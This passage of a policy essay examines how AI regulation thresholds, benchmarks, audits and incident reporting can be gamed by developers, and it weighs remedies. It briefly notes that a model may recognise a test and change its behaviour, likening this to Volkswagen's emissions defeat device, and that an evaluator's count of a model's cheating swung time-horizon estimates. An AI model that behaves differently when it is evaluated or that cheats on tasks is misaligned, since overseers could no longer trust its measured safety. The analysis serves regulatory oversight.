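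Such a precaution is sensible if a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But it replaces a measurement with the company's judgement, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether another company would have judged the same evidence differently. Better tests wouldn't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so whether a duty that began at 40 hours applied would have depended on how the evaluator counted cheating.

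A company can also rewrite its own policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. California has limited this freedom by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes the promises enforceable, but gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the thresholds vague.

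In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that providers partly wrote themselves. Decisions such as when to stop testing affect how safe a model appears, but no rule requires providers to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices that would leave providers free to make them as they like. This would reduce legal certainty only slightly, but a provider could still game the classification by stopping tests at a convenient moment and inventing a respectable reason afterwards.

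### Benchmarks as legal evidence

Article 51 allows regulators to use benchmarks as evidence of high-impact capabilities, so the quality of benchmarks is now a legal question. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Almost half of the articles that defined the ability being measured used a definition that experts dispute. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

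The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also doesn't cover the private tests for dangerous capabilities that developers and government institutes run, and those tests may be better or worse.

Uncertainty matters more for a legal cut-off than for a research comparison. Suppose a duty applies to any model that completes at least 20 per cent of a class of dangerous tasks, and a model's true rate is 25 per cent. On a test of 100 tasks, the model has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring below 20 per cent. If its developer may run three separate tests and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about 27 per cent. The Chatbot Arena dispute concerned the same kind of selection, but of the highest score.

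The choice of benchmark allows even more discretion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Capability tests mostly agreed, even when they claimed to measure different things. Safety tests with the same label often agreed only weakly. One bias score, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet developers often report it as their only bias result for new commercial models.

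Because the tests agree only weakly, a rule requiring "a recognised safety benchmark" would let a developer pick a favourable one. If a model had an even chance of passing each of five unrelated tests, it would have a 97 per cent chance of passing at least one. Real tests are somewhat related, so the true figure would be lower. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, since "bias" can cover several different things.

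In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) explain why governments accept such evidence. In most industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and an evaluator then checks products against it. In AI, companies and researchers publish evaluations without an agreed standard, and policymakers treat the results as if one existed. Abdu and Jacobs warn that this lack of consensus lets companies choose evaluations strategically. They show how companies and officials talk about evaluation, but they don't count how often companies have done this. Desai and colleagues' results supply part of the missing evidence by showing that the choice of evaluation would make a difference.

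Abdu and Jacobs want standards to come before evaluations and the public interest to be represented in both. Waiting for standards can delay regulation. The EU has postponed its rules for many high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because technical standards weren't ready, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Large companies can also shape standards to burden smaller rivals, as Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge.

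### Using several criteria at once

Adding criteria makes a rule harder to evade only if meeting any one of them is enough to trigger it. Suppose a developer has a 30 per cent chance of falling below the threshold on each of two independent tests. If either test triggers the duty, the developer escapes 9 per cent of the time. If both must be met, as with compute and revenue for California's fuller duties, it escapes 51 per cent of the time. Lawmakers require both in order to spare small firms, but this also gives developers another way to avoid the duty.

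The Commission's power to designate models belongs to the first kind. It reduces legal certainty, because a company can calculate its training compute but can't predict how officials will weigh a model's autonomy against its number of users. A provider could also limit whichever feature officials seem to care about most, for instance by releasing a model without tools and letting customers add them.

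The number of users is the easiest of these criteria to turn into a precise rule. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under this law in August 2026, as reported in National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The number of users is a close proxy for harms that grow with the audience, such as effects on elections, but it is useless for assessing a model that a hundred skilled people could use to attack a power grid. Companies can also dispute who counts as a user.

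### Revising the number on a schedule

A fixed review date keeps a threshold from being left unreviewed until it is outdated. California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but the legislature has to adopt them. In the EU, the Commission can act quickly but has no deadline.

Frequent revision makes planning harder, since a developer may start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. It also gives companies regular chances to lobby, and the French and German position shows that governments may lobby for them. Setting the threshold by formula would limit the lobbying. For example, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ if the largest run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷. But models between the old and new thresholds would then drop out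 of the law without having become any safer, and each company's duties would depend on what its rivals had trained. A group of developers could also keep the threshold low by hiding their largest runs, or high by exaggerating them.

### Unannounced audits

A developer can't prepare for an inspection it doesn't expect. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. The fraud came to light after researchers measured emissions from cars on the road. An evaluator can similarly test an AI model in normal use, through an ordinary customer account and with ordinary-looking tasks. This works less well if the model recognises the tasks as a test.

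The European AI Office has begun with written questions, sending its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself. It has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

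Capacity may be the tighter limit. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 40 models passed the threshold, the unit would have fewer than one person per model. Also, if inspectors can arrive at any time and test anything, companies can't be sure what compliance requires. Publishing a list of topics would reduce that uncertainty, but companies would then know what to prepare for. Inspectors who work inside a company for months learn much more, though they may come to depend on its staff for access and explanations.

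### Incident data

Incidents come from real use, so a developer can't improve its incident record just by preparing for a test. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and in November 2026 the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A count of reported incidents becomes misleading once it carries a penalty. Suppose one company has 50 incidents and detects 80 per cent of them, while another has 200 and detects 10 per cent. The first reports 40 and the second reports 20, so the more dangerous company looks twice as safe. A rule that punishes high counts therefore rewards poor monitoring. Regulators can reduce this effect by using reports to open inquiries and reserving the heaviest penalties for incidents that a company concealed. They would still need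 to define an incident. A loose definition leaves companies unsure what they must report, while a precise one encourages them to describe events so that they fall just outside it. Incident data also arrive too late to prevent harms that happen once and can't be reversed.

### Duties attached to the company

A duty on the developer as an organisation doesn't depend on the compute or score of any one model. It continues when the company replaces a model, and it can cover systems that the company uses only internally. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains such duties. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and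 compute, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

A number usually still determines which companies are covered, so the threshold problem moves from the model to the firm. Revenue or research spending changes more slowly than training methods, so it is easier to predict whether a law will apply. The duties themselves are harder to define. A court can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations, but "healthy" is a matter of opinion. The easiest way to game such a duty is to appoint the required people and ignore them, so an inspector would have to look for decisions those people had changed or delayed.

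### Oversight that checks its own instruments

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco (2026) start from the assumption that every measure will fail. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, they argue that regulators who simply replace each worn-out benchmark will always be late. They propose a body whose main job is to examine the evaluations themselves and to learn from the way each one fails. It would look for four warning signs:

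- models suddenly reach the top of a benchmark
- the scores of leading models bunch together
- scores rise while results in real use do not
- test material turns up in training data

Gasser and colleagues want every evaluation framework to carry a sunset clause, so that a benchmark loses its official status unless someone shows that it still works. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, and separate measures for different aspects of performance instead of a single score.

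Their premise that all metrics decay under enough pressure is stronger than the evidence supports. The ranking of models on ImageNet survived a decade of competition, and training loss has held up under heavier pressure than any benchmark. They also write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is under way, but most adaptation happens when developers train the next version. A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, but its parameters normally stay fixed during the test. The proposal doesn't need either claim, because it is enough that some measures fail and nobody knows in advance which.

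A gap between scores and results in use is a much more informative warning sign than bunched scores or a sudden jump, because it compares the measure with something nearer the goal. Scores can bunch together because the models are equally good, and a jump can come from a better training method. Evidence of a gap also costs the most to collect, and governments have neglected it. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is still less developed than testing before it.

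A sunset clause reduces legal certainty more than any other repair here, because a company may design a product around a test that expires before the product is ready. If the duty ends when a benchmark lapses without a replacement, developers who dislike the duty could also escape it by prolonging the experts' disagreement over a new benchmark. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the old test in force until a new one is ready, but an invalid test might then stay in use for years. A better default would be to keep the duty after the test expires and require the developer to show by other means that its model is safe.
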